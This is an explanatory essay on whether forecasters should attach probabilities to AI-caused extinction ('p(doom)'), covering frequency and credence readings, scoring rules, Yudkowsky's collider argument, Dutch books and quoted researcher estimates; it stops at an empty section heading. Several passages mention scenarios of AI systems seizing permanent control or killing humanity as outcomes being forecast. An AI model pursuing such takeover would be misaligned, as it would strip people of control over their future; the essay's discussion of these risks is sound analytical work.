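# Should forecasters put numbers on AI extinction risk before the reasoning is settled?

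## What a probability of AI extinction claims

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's credence, or degree of belief, that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. It is expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. AI researchers, company heads and journalists discuss these numbers publicly. They disagree about how high the probability is, and some think nobody should state one yet.

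Suppose Anna and Ben both work on AI safety, and both say the risk is 20%. Anna means the chance that every human will be dead because of AI within ten years, allowing for whatever governments and companies will do to prevent it. Ben means the chance that humanity will permanently lose control of its future, at any date, if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most kinds of mental work. He isn't sure anyone will build AGI, and he thinks many people might survive if someone did, so he might well say 4% if asked Anna's question. A third colleague might tell them both not to share their numbers until they can explain how the catastrophe would happen and stick to that explanation for more than a month.

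### Two readings of probability

Mathematicians mostly agree on the rules that probabilities obey. What the numbers are about is an older quarrel.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases. A die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four because it does so in about a sixth of a long run of throws. When an insurer gives a driver a 5% chance of making a claim this year, it means that about 5% of similar drivers make a claim in a year. Those similar drivers form a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of a new case. The same driver belongs to many classes (forty-year-olds, city dwellers, people who had an accident last year), and each has its own frequency of claims.

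Extinction can happen only once, and it hasn't happened, so a strict frequentist can say that it has no probability. The alternative is to estimate its probability from a class of similar events, but the choice of class largely determines the answer. The frequency of extinction is zero among technologies that people feared and then lived with, but not among meetings between a human species and a more capable rival, such as the one that the Neanderthals did not survive. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Isaac King (2024) complained that his opponents on Twitter chose their classes selectively. He said they could find a base rate for any event about which they already had an intuition, and dismissed other base rates as too speculative. King was part of that dispute, and the same charge would apply to a worried person who chose the Neanderthals first.

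On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability is a credence, meaning how confident someone is that an event will happen, so it can in principle apply to one-off events. Anna's 20% means that she finds extinction within ten years as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Philosophers also explain credences through bets. Anna would consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs, though the ticket is a poor illustration for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect. On this reading, the number describes Anna's opinion, and someone with the same evidence but different starting assumptions can say 2% without making an arithmetic error.

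People who state a p(doom) generally mean it in the second sense. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a subjective probability and adds that there is no standard method for calculating it. Many listeners, however, take it in the first sense. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the effect to hearing an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. Inside a laboratory, according to the article, the same 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

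### Calibration and scoring

A stranger has reason to care about Anna's credences if she has a good record. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event should happen about one time in five. Frequencies therefore serve as a check on the forecaster. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

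So forecasters also use scoring rules, which grade each forecast against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score, in its penalty form, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually occurred. Lower is better in both. Here are two forecasts of the same event:

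| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true credence. If her credence is q and she reports p, her expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If she believes 10% but says 1% to sound calm, she raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.090 to 0.098. The same misreport raises her expected logarithmic penalty more, from 0.33 to 0.47, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty.

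If the event is extinction, the two forecasters' Brier scores will differ by only about 0.01 if it doesn't happen, and nobody will be left to score them if it does. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with experts' vague forecasts. He tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is about the death of all humans.

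Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint to Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A single probability can hardly meet that standard if it is applied strictly, since neither rain nor sunshine refutes a 20% chance of rain. Weather forecasters get around this by making thousands of forecasts, but extinction forecasters have no such series. They could all still follow the first half of Tetlock's remedy by saying exactly what event their number refers to, though many don't.

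### The choices inside the phrase

King listed four things that people mean by p(doom). Two are the chance that AI kills us within a set period, either 5 to 10 years or 80 to 200 years. The other two are the chance that we die shortly after AGI arrives, if it does, and the chance that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives, if it does. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at almost everything. He said p(doom) could also mean "like 10 other things", and that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills us.

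Ben's case shows how far these drift apart. Suppose he gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and 90% within a hundred. He gives AGI an 80% chance of leading quickly to superintelligence, and superintelligence a 25% chance of taking control for good. He thinks it an even chance that such a takeover kills everyone. Multiplying through, and treating the later steps as quick once AGI exists:

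| What "p(doom)" means | Permanent loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 8% | 4% |
| Within 100 years | 18% | 9% |
| If AGI arrives | 20% | 10% |
| If superintelligence arrives | 25% | 12.5% |

Any of the eight figures could be Ben's p(doom), even though his beliefs are the same in every cell. As King pointed out, the choice of figure also changes what people then argue about. Someone who disputes Ben's 4% may be disputing how soon AGI will come, or whether today's language models can reach it at all, while someone who disputes the 25% is arguing about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

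The two columns are also easy to confuse. Extinction is the death of all humans, while existential catastrophe also covers permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and people use "doom" for either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds a third meaning, the collapse of civilization. A commenter under King's post imagined a conversation in which one speaker says 90%, meaning disempowerment. The other replies 5%, meaning extinction, although he considers disempowerment 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. The first speaker wrongly concludes that the second expects humanity to stay in charge.

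In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, told a podcast that he saw "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai used only the upper end in the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, which was his probability that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. At the same time he gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within those ten years, with nearly half of that 20% coming from causes other than takeover, such as more destructive wars. These estimates can all be consistent with one another, but none is strictly a probability of extinction.

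Christiano's estimate also depended heavily on what people do in the meantime. He put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. Someone who gives the second figure without stating that assumption can sound three times as worried as someone who shares the same view but gives the first.

A probability can also be either the speaker's own impression or a figure adjusted for what other informed people think, a distinction King mentions only in passing. The press usually reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes him in 2024 saying that he thinks the risk is above 50%. The higher figure was his own impression, before he allowed for the opinions of others.

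### From forum shorthand to front page

The term "p(doom)" began as forum slang. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, follows a *New York Times* report in tracing it to a Boston programmer in 2009, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with popularising it. The programmer was Tim Tyler, who commented on LessWrong and was not an alarmist. In 2010 he used the term to suggest that an organisation raising money to save the world might be a poor source for an estimate of doom.

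The term came into wider use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. That March, the SSC Podcast (2023), which carries the blogger Scott Alexander's essays, listed figures ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky. Alexander said about 33% if forced to give his own figure, and warned that one entry on his list answered only "a somewhat related question". Less than a year later, King wanted his own side to drop the term, which he thought had become a sign of group membership.

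In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that Axios says drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that the figure was not a company estimate and that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

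Hubinger's figure is unusually well specified, with an event and a date, but it was still misreported within the month. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the date as "this decade", though the article itself has it right. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly and then restates it as "by 2030". If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance by the start of 2030 would be between 3% and 4%, and Hubinger presumably expects more of the risk to fall late. L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported a different 10%, from more than 270 experts, which was the chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards, an event far short of extinction.

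Other recent figures vary widely. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, as saying "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", and he has told Scripps News that he means literally everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". According to Axios, Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls all such estimates wild guesses but still considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

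Hubinger, Hinton and Soares answered nearly the same question, so the gap between 10% and over 50% looks like a real disagreement. Amodei's 25% can't be compared with their estimates, because it has no date and an outcome that goes "really badly" may leave most people alive.

People take roughly three positions on whether to state such numbers. The first is to wait for a settled model, meaning an account of how extinction would happen whose parts and resulting estimate no longer change each time someone reworks it. The second is to give a number now, label it a guess and revise it later, because a listener learns more from "10%" than from "worried". The third is to give only a range or a conditional estimate, which is a probability given a stated assumption. Christiano's most recent warning, in September 2026, included a condition but no number. He wrote only that he expects a permanent loss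 of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

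## The argument for settling the model before giving a number

The argument for holding back a number took shape in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay about a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky wrote that "numbers should come from numbers" and advised people not to make up probabilities unless they have a decent basis for them.

Yudkowsky thought that the laws of probability govern all uncertain reasoning, much as physics governs a thrown ball, but that people usually can't do the calculations. A fielder who tried to give every landing spot a probability, and to revise them all at each glance, would drop the ball. The brain has wordless ways of catching it, and Yudkowsky thought that gut feelings of uncertainty often work the same way. Someone who turns such a feeling into "one in a thousand" may lose information that the feeling carried. She may also start to believe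 that the events she labels this way happen one time in a thousand, and few people are that well calibrated.

The comparison overstates the case for gut feeling, though, because a fielder has caught thousands of balls and learned at once from every miss. Nobody has had any practice with extinction, so there is less reason to think the feeling is better than the number someone bases on it.

Yudkowsky conceded that putting a number on a feeling can expose inconsistencies such as the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be likelier than one of them alone. He also conceded that almost any real numerical basis is better than a vague feeling. He objected to numbers produced without a numerical procedure, and the summary of his essay in *Seq Rerun: When (Not) To Use Probabilities* covers only that case.

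Asking for a numerical procedure isn't quite the same as asking for a settled model. Anna's account of how AI escapes human control could stay the same for years, and she could still have no procedure for turning it into a percentage. An insurer has a procedure for calculating drivers' risk but revises it every year. The two demands happen to arise together for AI extinction because there is no table of past cases and the accounts keep changing.

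*The reluctance to give probabilities* (Nelson, 2008) discusses a puzzle from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Raiffa argued that a fair coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads, and that someone with no idea whether the world's greatest boxer or the world's greatest wrestler would win a fight should also give the wrestler 0.5. Most people accept the first number but resist the second. One reason Nelson offered is the weight of evidence. Nothing learned before the toss will change the fair coin's 0.5, while an hour of watching old fights might move the wrestler's probability to 0.8 or 0.2. Until someone watches them, though, the same bets make sense in both cases. P(doom) is much more like the fight than the coin, and the dispute is partly about whether a forecaster should give a number that she expects to change.

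### The collider

Yudkowsky's test case was the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start up. Physicists had argued from several angles that it couldn't destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks replied that their papers might be wrong. He put the chance of an error in the theory, model or calculations at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the collider would destroy the world if there was such an error also at 1 in 1,000 or more. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at least one in a million. At one in a million, the expected toll would be about 6,700 deaths, given the world's population at the time.

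Yudkowsky said he would not have objected to this reasoning if it had been put in words. He objected to the "air of authority" that the numbers gave it. He also thought the numbers hid the consequences of applying the same rule to other experiments and created the illusion that one more physics paper might change the decision. Anyone can say that a paper might be wrong and that the consequences would then be unknown, so no paper can ever remove the worry. He proposed instead to debate whether people should, as a general rule, ban physics experiments whenever they can't be certain of the safety arguments. He expected people debating a rule to remember more historical cases.

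Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg published an argument of the same shape in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the disaster and let A be the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. A physicist who calculates that the risk is one in a billion has supplied only P(X|A). With the conference speaker's two figures for the rest, the total is about 1.001 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. If the physicist improves her calculation until it gives one in a trillion, the total hardly moves.

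So Yudkowsky was right about papers that only refine an existing argument, but the formula also gives a case where he was wrong. Suppose physicists find a second safety argument that also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound and would fail independently of the first. The chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total risk falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. A paper presenting that argument ought to change the decision if the higher risk was the obstacle. The gain is smaller if the two arguments share a theory, because they can then fail together.

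His complaint about numbers out of thin air is stronger, but it applies more to P(X|not A) than to P(not A). There is some record of how often scientific papers turn out to be wrong, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used journals' retraction rate as a starting point for P(not A). Nobody has a similar record of what happens when a paper about the safety of the world is wrong. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay thought that current physics almost certainly contains errors, since its main theories contradict each other, but that an error of just the kind that destroys the Earth was far less likely than the speaker supposed. If P(X|not A) is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the risk from a flawed argument drops from one in a million to one in a billion. Another commenter asked for the probability that the collider would *save* the world, through some discovery that prevents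 a later catastrophe. That chance could easily be as large, and nobody has a better way to estimate it.

A third commenter defended guessing, but he would rather guess the probability of each step and multiply than guess the overall risk directly. He pointed out that a person's direct guess will usually differ from the product of her guesses about the steps, and will probably be higher. Multiplying is sensible because it removes one known error, but the result still depends on guesses about the steps.

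The same formula works for AI, where the probabilities are less extreme. Suppose Anna's account of the next decade implies a 2% risk of extinction. She thinks the account has a 60% chance of being right, and she would put the risk at 30% if she learned it was wrong. Her overall figure is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30%, or 13.2%. She can give this number before settling her model because her doubt about the model is one of the inputs. A defender of waiting can reply that 12 of the 13.2 percentage points come from the 30%, which is her least supported input because it describes what she would believe if she were wrong in some way she can't yet describe.

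### The inconsistency Yudkowsky left alone

Yudkowsky admitted that his own attitude to the collider was inconsistent. A lottery device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him much more than switching on the collider. But when he asked himself whether he could make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, his answer was no. That answer implies that the collider was more dangerous than the lottery device.

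Yudkowsky declined to fix the inconsistency by adjusting one of the numbers. He said that would be like scribbling on two conflicting maps until they matched, which would make them consistent but no more accurate. One commenter replied that he should at least try to work out which of the two beliefs he held more firmly. Another suspected that the count of a million statements was his real estimate and that his calm about the collider was overconfidence. This commenter proposed lowering the odds of the lottery until Yudkowsky no longer found it more frightening than the collider. The ratio between the original odds and the final ones would measure his overconfidence. The same commenter argued that someone could use the inconsistency to lead him through a circle of trades that left him worse off, an argument related to the Dutch books that philosophers use to defend the probability rules.

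Whatever the right fix was, Yudkowsky found the problem by asking himself for numbers. Without them, "Surely it's safe" and "that lottery is terrifying" don't visibly conflict.

In a comment under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's rule would forbid numbers for most of what Hanson thinks about, because most reasoning about social matters doesn't start from numbers. He recommended picking an arbitrary number and being very willing to revise it at the slightest sign that it doesn't fit the others. Being forced to pick numbers, he said, can be "a great and powerful discipline" for finding errors. He named anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure, as the biggest problem. Another commenter replied that anchoring is a reason not to start with an arbitrary figure. Hanson's method works only for people who do revise their numbers, and how many do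 is a question for experiments.

The essay contains one made-up probability, and it may be a joke. Yudkowsky wrote that the speaker's side would have used the same argument and the same numbers whatever physics papers had come out, and gave this a probability of 75%. A commenter who assumed Yudkowsky was joking still found the figure useful, because he would otherwise have thought Yudkowsky felt more strongly.

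### Five objections to p(doom)

Yudkowsky returned to the subject after people began trading p(doom) figures at parties. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread from X in which he gave five objections:

1. A useful probability of doom would be conditional on what people do about AI.
2. People with the same number may have wildly different models.
3. The figures are very rough, and forcing intuitions into that form may do violence to a person's own thinking. He said that he doesn't make his own mind work that way.
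4. Most people lack the elementary training in calibration that they would need to express such a number meaningfully.
5. In practice p(doom) works like an astrological sign, and this makes it harder to think without pressure about the factual questions that should produce a guess only "at the very end".

Two forecasters can give the same number while holding different models of the risk. Say that Anna and a colleague both put extinction at 20%, but Anna expects an AI system to seize control, while her colleague expects terrorists to get an obedient system to design a pathogen. Tighter checks on who may use the best AI systems would do a lot about the colleague's worry and little about Anna's. Their matching numbers don't show this difference, but neither would matching statements that they are "very worried". Forecasters can solve this problem by explaining what they expect to happen as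 well as giving a number. Training would answer the objection about lack of training. Only the remark about violence to one's own thinking counts against having a number at all, and it may be true of some people and not others.

He suggested instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The commenter 1a3orn asked whose policy he meant, since a United Nations treaty, American regulation and the conduct of the leading laboratories are very different things, and noted that any answer would depend on the same hidden models as p(doom) does. Someone else asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the probability of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, which nobody answers by saying that a new hinge has only a certain probability of working. The reply was that history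 is harder to fix than a door, and that no one in 1920 could have named the minimum policy sufficient to keep Germany from invading France for fifty years.

The question about "prevent" most weakens the argument for settling the model first, because answering it means considering probability again. Anyone who says a treaty would be sufficient must have some idea of how much risk they would tolerate afterwards.

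Other commenters saw nothing wrong with asking for the probability of an AI takeover. One thought it would be "crazy" to discuss that risk without ever giving a bottom line. Another argued that anyone who works on preventing a takeover should have models that yield a rough prediction. This commenter constantly estimates the risk under particular assumptions, such as a leading company being three years ahead of its rivals. Estimates like these result from the work and also inform it. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda was objecting to a different kind of number, the off-the-cuff estimate, when he declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that the habit of asking for such numbers wrongly implies that they matter.

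### The unfinished program

A commenter in the same discussion gave the fullest argument for waiting until the model settles. The commenter compared a credence, which summarizes someone's thoughts, to an average, which summarizes a set of data. An average of 7 could come from 6, 7 and 8 or from 1, 1 and 19. If two people at a party both say "seven", they will assume that they agree. This leaves them worse off than before they spoke, when they at least knew that they knew nothing about each other's data. The problem is milder in data science, because two analysts can reasonably assume that their models are broadly similar, but nobody can assume that about models of AI extinction.

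The commenter then compared a model of AI risk to a computer program. A programmer sometimes runs a half-written program to check the code for errors, knowing that the output is meaningless because required parts are missing. Similarly, the commenter generates numbers privately to clarify the qualitative questions, and starts to pay attention to a number only when it comes out about the same as the last few times. The commenter also leaves numbers out of LessWrong posts, because otherwise about half of the replies would be about the number.

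The other person in this exchange accepted that people often overestimate how much they agree. They thought the best solution was to teach people how numbers mislead and to publish scenarios alongside the numbers, which would keep the clarity of numbers and the ability to check them for consistency.

The comparison with a program is imperfect because a programmer can usually wait until the program is finished before using it. Anna has to decide this year whether to stay in AI safety, and a government has to decide whether to regulate, so each acts on some view of the risk even if the model isn't ready. An unfinished model can also support a partial conclusion. For example, its estimate is a lower bound if the missing parts could only add routes to extinction.

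### When is a model settled?

If "settled" means that the estimate will never change again, every forecast is premature. Meteorologists revise tomorrow's forecast several times, and few people think they should withhold it until it is final.

The commenter's own test is more reasonable, and it can be made exact. Suppose Anna reworks her model from scratch four times on the same evidence, without looking at her earlier answers. Her estimate is settled to within a few points if she gets 18%, 22%, 20% and 19%, but not if she gets 3%, 40%, 12% and 25%. The evidence has to stay the same because an estimate should change when there is real news. With AI, it is hard to separate changes due to new evidence from changes due to unsettled reasoning, since new systems come out every few months and each one is a reason both to update the estimate and to rethink the model.

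A number can pass this test without being reliable. Anna might get 20% each time because she remembers 20%, or because she has stopped thinking of anything new about the subject. Nate Soares and Yann LeCun both seem to have fairly stable views of the risk, but their views are too far apart for both to be right. A rule that only people with settled models may give numbers would probably include both men and exclude Geoffrey Hinton, who has said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. It isn't obvious that such a rule would leave the public better informed.

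A stricter standard is that people who start from different assumptions should agree before anyone gives a number. Engineers can come close to this for a bridge because they have load tests and a long history of collapses, and enough data will eventually outweigh most differences in their starting assumptions. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that a bridge's chance of collapse and a p(doom) of 15% differ in structure, even though people write both as percentages. If so, more reflection won't necessarily bring the AI estimates together, and a forecaster who waits for agreement may not have it before a catastrophe happens.

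The most workable version of the argument defines "settled" relative to a purpose. Anna's results, which range from 3% to 40%, are useless to someone who needs to know whether the risk is 10% or 15%. But they are all above 1%, so her model is already settled for a decision that depends only on whether the risk exceeds 1%. She can report the whole range and say that it comes from reworking the same evidence. This version takes the commenter's worry into account, but it no longer supports withholding numbers.

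### Vague, fatalistic and still useful

The debate resumed on LessWrong in 2026, when a critic called p(doom) hopelessly vague. He had met people who put p(doom) at about zero because they thought AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but keep a few thousand people alive for study. He argued that "P(doom) = 40%" sounds precise, so people don't notice that they mean different things by it. He didn't object to statements like "I'm worried about climate change", because everyone can tell that they are vague.

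He also argued that a person's final probability doesn't show what they have learned. A born pessimist might start at odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, then find evidence for survival strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of 11, to 9 to 1. His p(doom) would still be 90%, which sounds alarming even though the evidence he found was good news.

Liron Shapira, whose show *Doom Debates* asks guests for their p(doom), accepted part of this argument. If nearly everyone put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%, he said, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. He recalled a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball that became much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. He said the answer may carry only about one bit of information,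 as much as a single yes or no, but that discussion should start there. He believes his guests' policy views mostly follow from their numbers. But people may instead choose a number that suits the policy they already want, and it is hard to tell from a debate which has happened.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a similar case from private conversations. Its author asks people who work at AI companies for their number. If someone says 80%, the two of them can go straight to discussing what a person in that position should do. If the answer is below 1%, the author concludes that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". In both cases the number is a way to get to the question "why?", and its accuracy hardly matters. The author's own figure is about 80%, though they admit to being badly calibrated on such things. Using numbers this way avoids Yudkowsky's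 complaint about calibration, since nobody is relying on the 80% to be right, but it is open to his complaint about astrological signs. A person who has studied the arguments for years and still says 0.5% will be presumed ignorant because of the number.

There is a little evidence that a well-defined number can show where people disagree. A participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk said in the 2026 discussion that arguing over a precise version of p(doom) had been frustrating but had shown him that the main dispute was about whether AI would transform the world this century at all. This is one person's recollection, but it matches what the defenders say should happen. The number was useful there because the organisers had defined the event.

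The critic also accused forecasters of fatalism. If a man tells his wife that he sees an 8% chance of divorce within five years, she may take it as a lack of commitment and answer with 14%, and the forecasts start to damage the marriage. The critic feared similar harm from leaders who predict that their rivals will never slow down. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* had similarly argued that a figure which doesn't depend on our response makes extinction look like a constant of physics. One reply in 2026 was that a person's credence already allows for what that person will do, and that for nearly everyone, the risk differs by less than 0.01 percentage points between their best and worst choices. That seems right for a private citizen with no influence over AI, but it is a poor defence for the head of an AI company.

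### "Surely" and "99.5%"

In 2008 Yudkowsky said that he generally wrote "maybe", "probably" and "surely" because made-up percentages would look silly. He has mostly kept to words on AI too, though he has expressed little doubt. He and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes him as publicly giving misaligned AI a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone. When the commenter Orthonormal suggested that one of his essays had encouraged the p(doom) habit, Yudkowsky answered that it was about changing the odds of survival and was not meant to give an absolute number. He has been less strict in conversation. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), in The New York Times, opens with the reporter recalling that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill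 him.

Yudkowsky has a fair defence of the verbal forecasts. People can be sure that a snowman in the garden won't last until July without calculating a percentage, and he thinks the case against building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is about that strong. His rule that numbers should come from numbers doesn't apply to a claim with no number in it, but his worry about calibration does. There is no reason to trust people's judgment when they say "surely" if they can't be trusted to say "one in a thousand" about things that happen one time in a thousand.

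The number at least lets a listener check how confident the forecaster is in his argument, which she can't do with "Everyone dies", though it sounds just as certain. Suppose humanity would have an even chance of surviving if Yudkowsky's account of AI turned out to be wrong. An overall survival chance of only 0.5% then means the account has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. A listener who finds that too confident for an argument about machines that don't exist yet can say by how much.

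## What probability theory and decision analysis ask for

The commenter who warned Yudkowsky about a circle of losing trades drew on a theory about a century old. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which she would bet on it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory a few years later. Both concluded that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is inconsistent.

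### The betting argument

De Finetti measured degrees of belief with a standard bet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes. A ticket costs qS and pays a stake S if some claim is true and nothing if it is false. The fraction q is the betting quotient. A person's fair price for the ticket is the price at which she would sell it as readily as buy it. If Anna's fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar is 20 cents, her betting quotient is 0.2, and de Finetti took this to be her degree of belief in the claim.

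A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee one side a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplest example, someone is 51% confident that a claim is true and 51% confident that it is false. She pays 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false, or $1.02 in all. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses two cents whatever happens.

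Few people make that mistake when the two claims are side by side, but it is easier to make after splitting an event into parts, as people who estimate AI risk often do. Suppose Anna gives a 20% chance that Congress will pass its first AI licensing law in 2027 and a 20% chance that it will do so in 2028, but says 50% when asked about the two years together. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the law passes in either year, and buys from her a $1 ticket on each year for 20 cents apiece, so she has paid 50 cents and received 40.

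| What happens | She collects | She pays out | Net result, with ticket prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes in 2027 | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| Law passes in 2028 | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −10 cents |

She can protect herself only by making the parts add up to the whole. The Dutch book theorem generalises this to say that whenever betting quotients break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the quotients follow the rules, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss.

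Ramsey and de Finetti thought of Anna's fault as a kind of inconsistency. She valued the same prospect at 40 cents and at 50 cents, depending on how the bookmaker described it, which is a mistake even if nobody ever takes her money. As a warning about money, the argument is weak, because Anna can refuse to bet or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that someone could also take the opposite side of every bet and hand her a certain *gain* of ten cents, which he called a "Czech Book". He showed how to repair the argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.

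### What consistency leaves open

A person who puts AI extinction at 90% and survival at 10% is consistent, or what philosophers call coherent, and so is a person who puts them at 0.001% and 99.999%. Coherence rules out some combinations of probabilities but almost no single probability.

The theorems also assume a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody has for AI. A forecaster can assign consistent probabilities to the routes to catastrophe she has thought of and still have overlooked the most likely one.

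Coherence also does not require anyone to write a number down. In *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on reasoning with explicit probabilities, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that the theorems require only that people act *as if* they were weighing probabilities and values. He compares this to the way most people eat about the same number of calories each day without counting them. He doubts that people meet even the "as if" standard in real life.

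Defenders of early numbers sometimes reply that every choice already implies a probability. In Karnofsky's example, a traveller can pay $10 for insurance that refunds a $500 air fare, and he thinks there is a 1% chance that he will need it. The expected refund is $5, so he shouldn't buy it. The policy would break even at 2%, so someone who buys it is acting as if the chance were at least that high. Likewise, a government that turns down a cheap safety measure is acting as if the risk were below some level, even if it has never stated a probability.

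This argument has some merit, but a single choice reveals little. Someone who refuses the insurance might put the probability at 1.9% or at zero. Someone might also buy it while thinking the chance is below 2%, because losing $500 at once would hurt her more than losing $10 fifty times. The government might believe the danger is large but doubt that the measure would work. And if a person's choices are inconsistent, no single probability fits them all. Yudkowsky's calm about the collider and his alarm about the lottery, for example, implied different probabilities.

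*The Credence Assumption* objects to an earlier step in the theory, a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Under this theorem, any measure of belief that meets three conditions has to behave like a probability. The first condition is that a single real number can represent how strongly a person believes something. The essay does not accept this condition. It argues that no law of nature requires it, and that the supposed laws of rationality, unlike physical laws, no longer hold once a person stops assuming it. The essay accepts probability as a tool for poker or machine learning, but for important decisions it favors brainstorming, advice and criticism from other people.

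He is right that a theorem can't force anyone to accept its premises. Discussion can also turn up an option nobody had listed, which a formula won't do. But somebody eventually has to choose, and if the choice depends on whether a danger is remote or likely, the people discussing it need a way to tell each other which they think it is.

### Numbers for things that happen once

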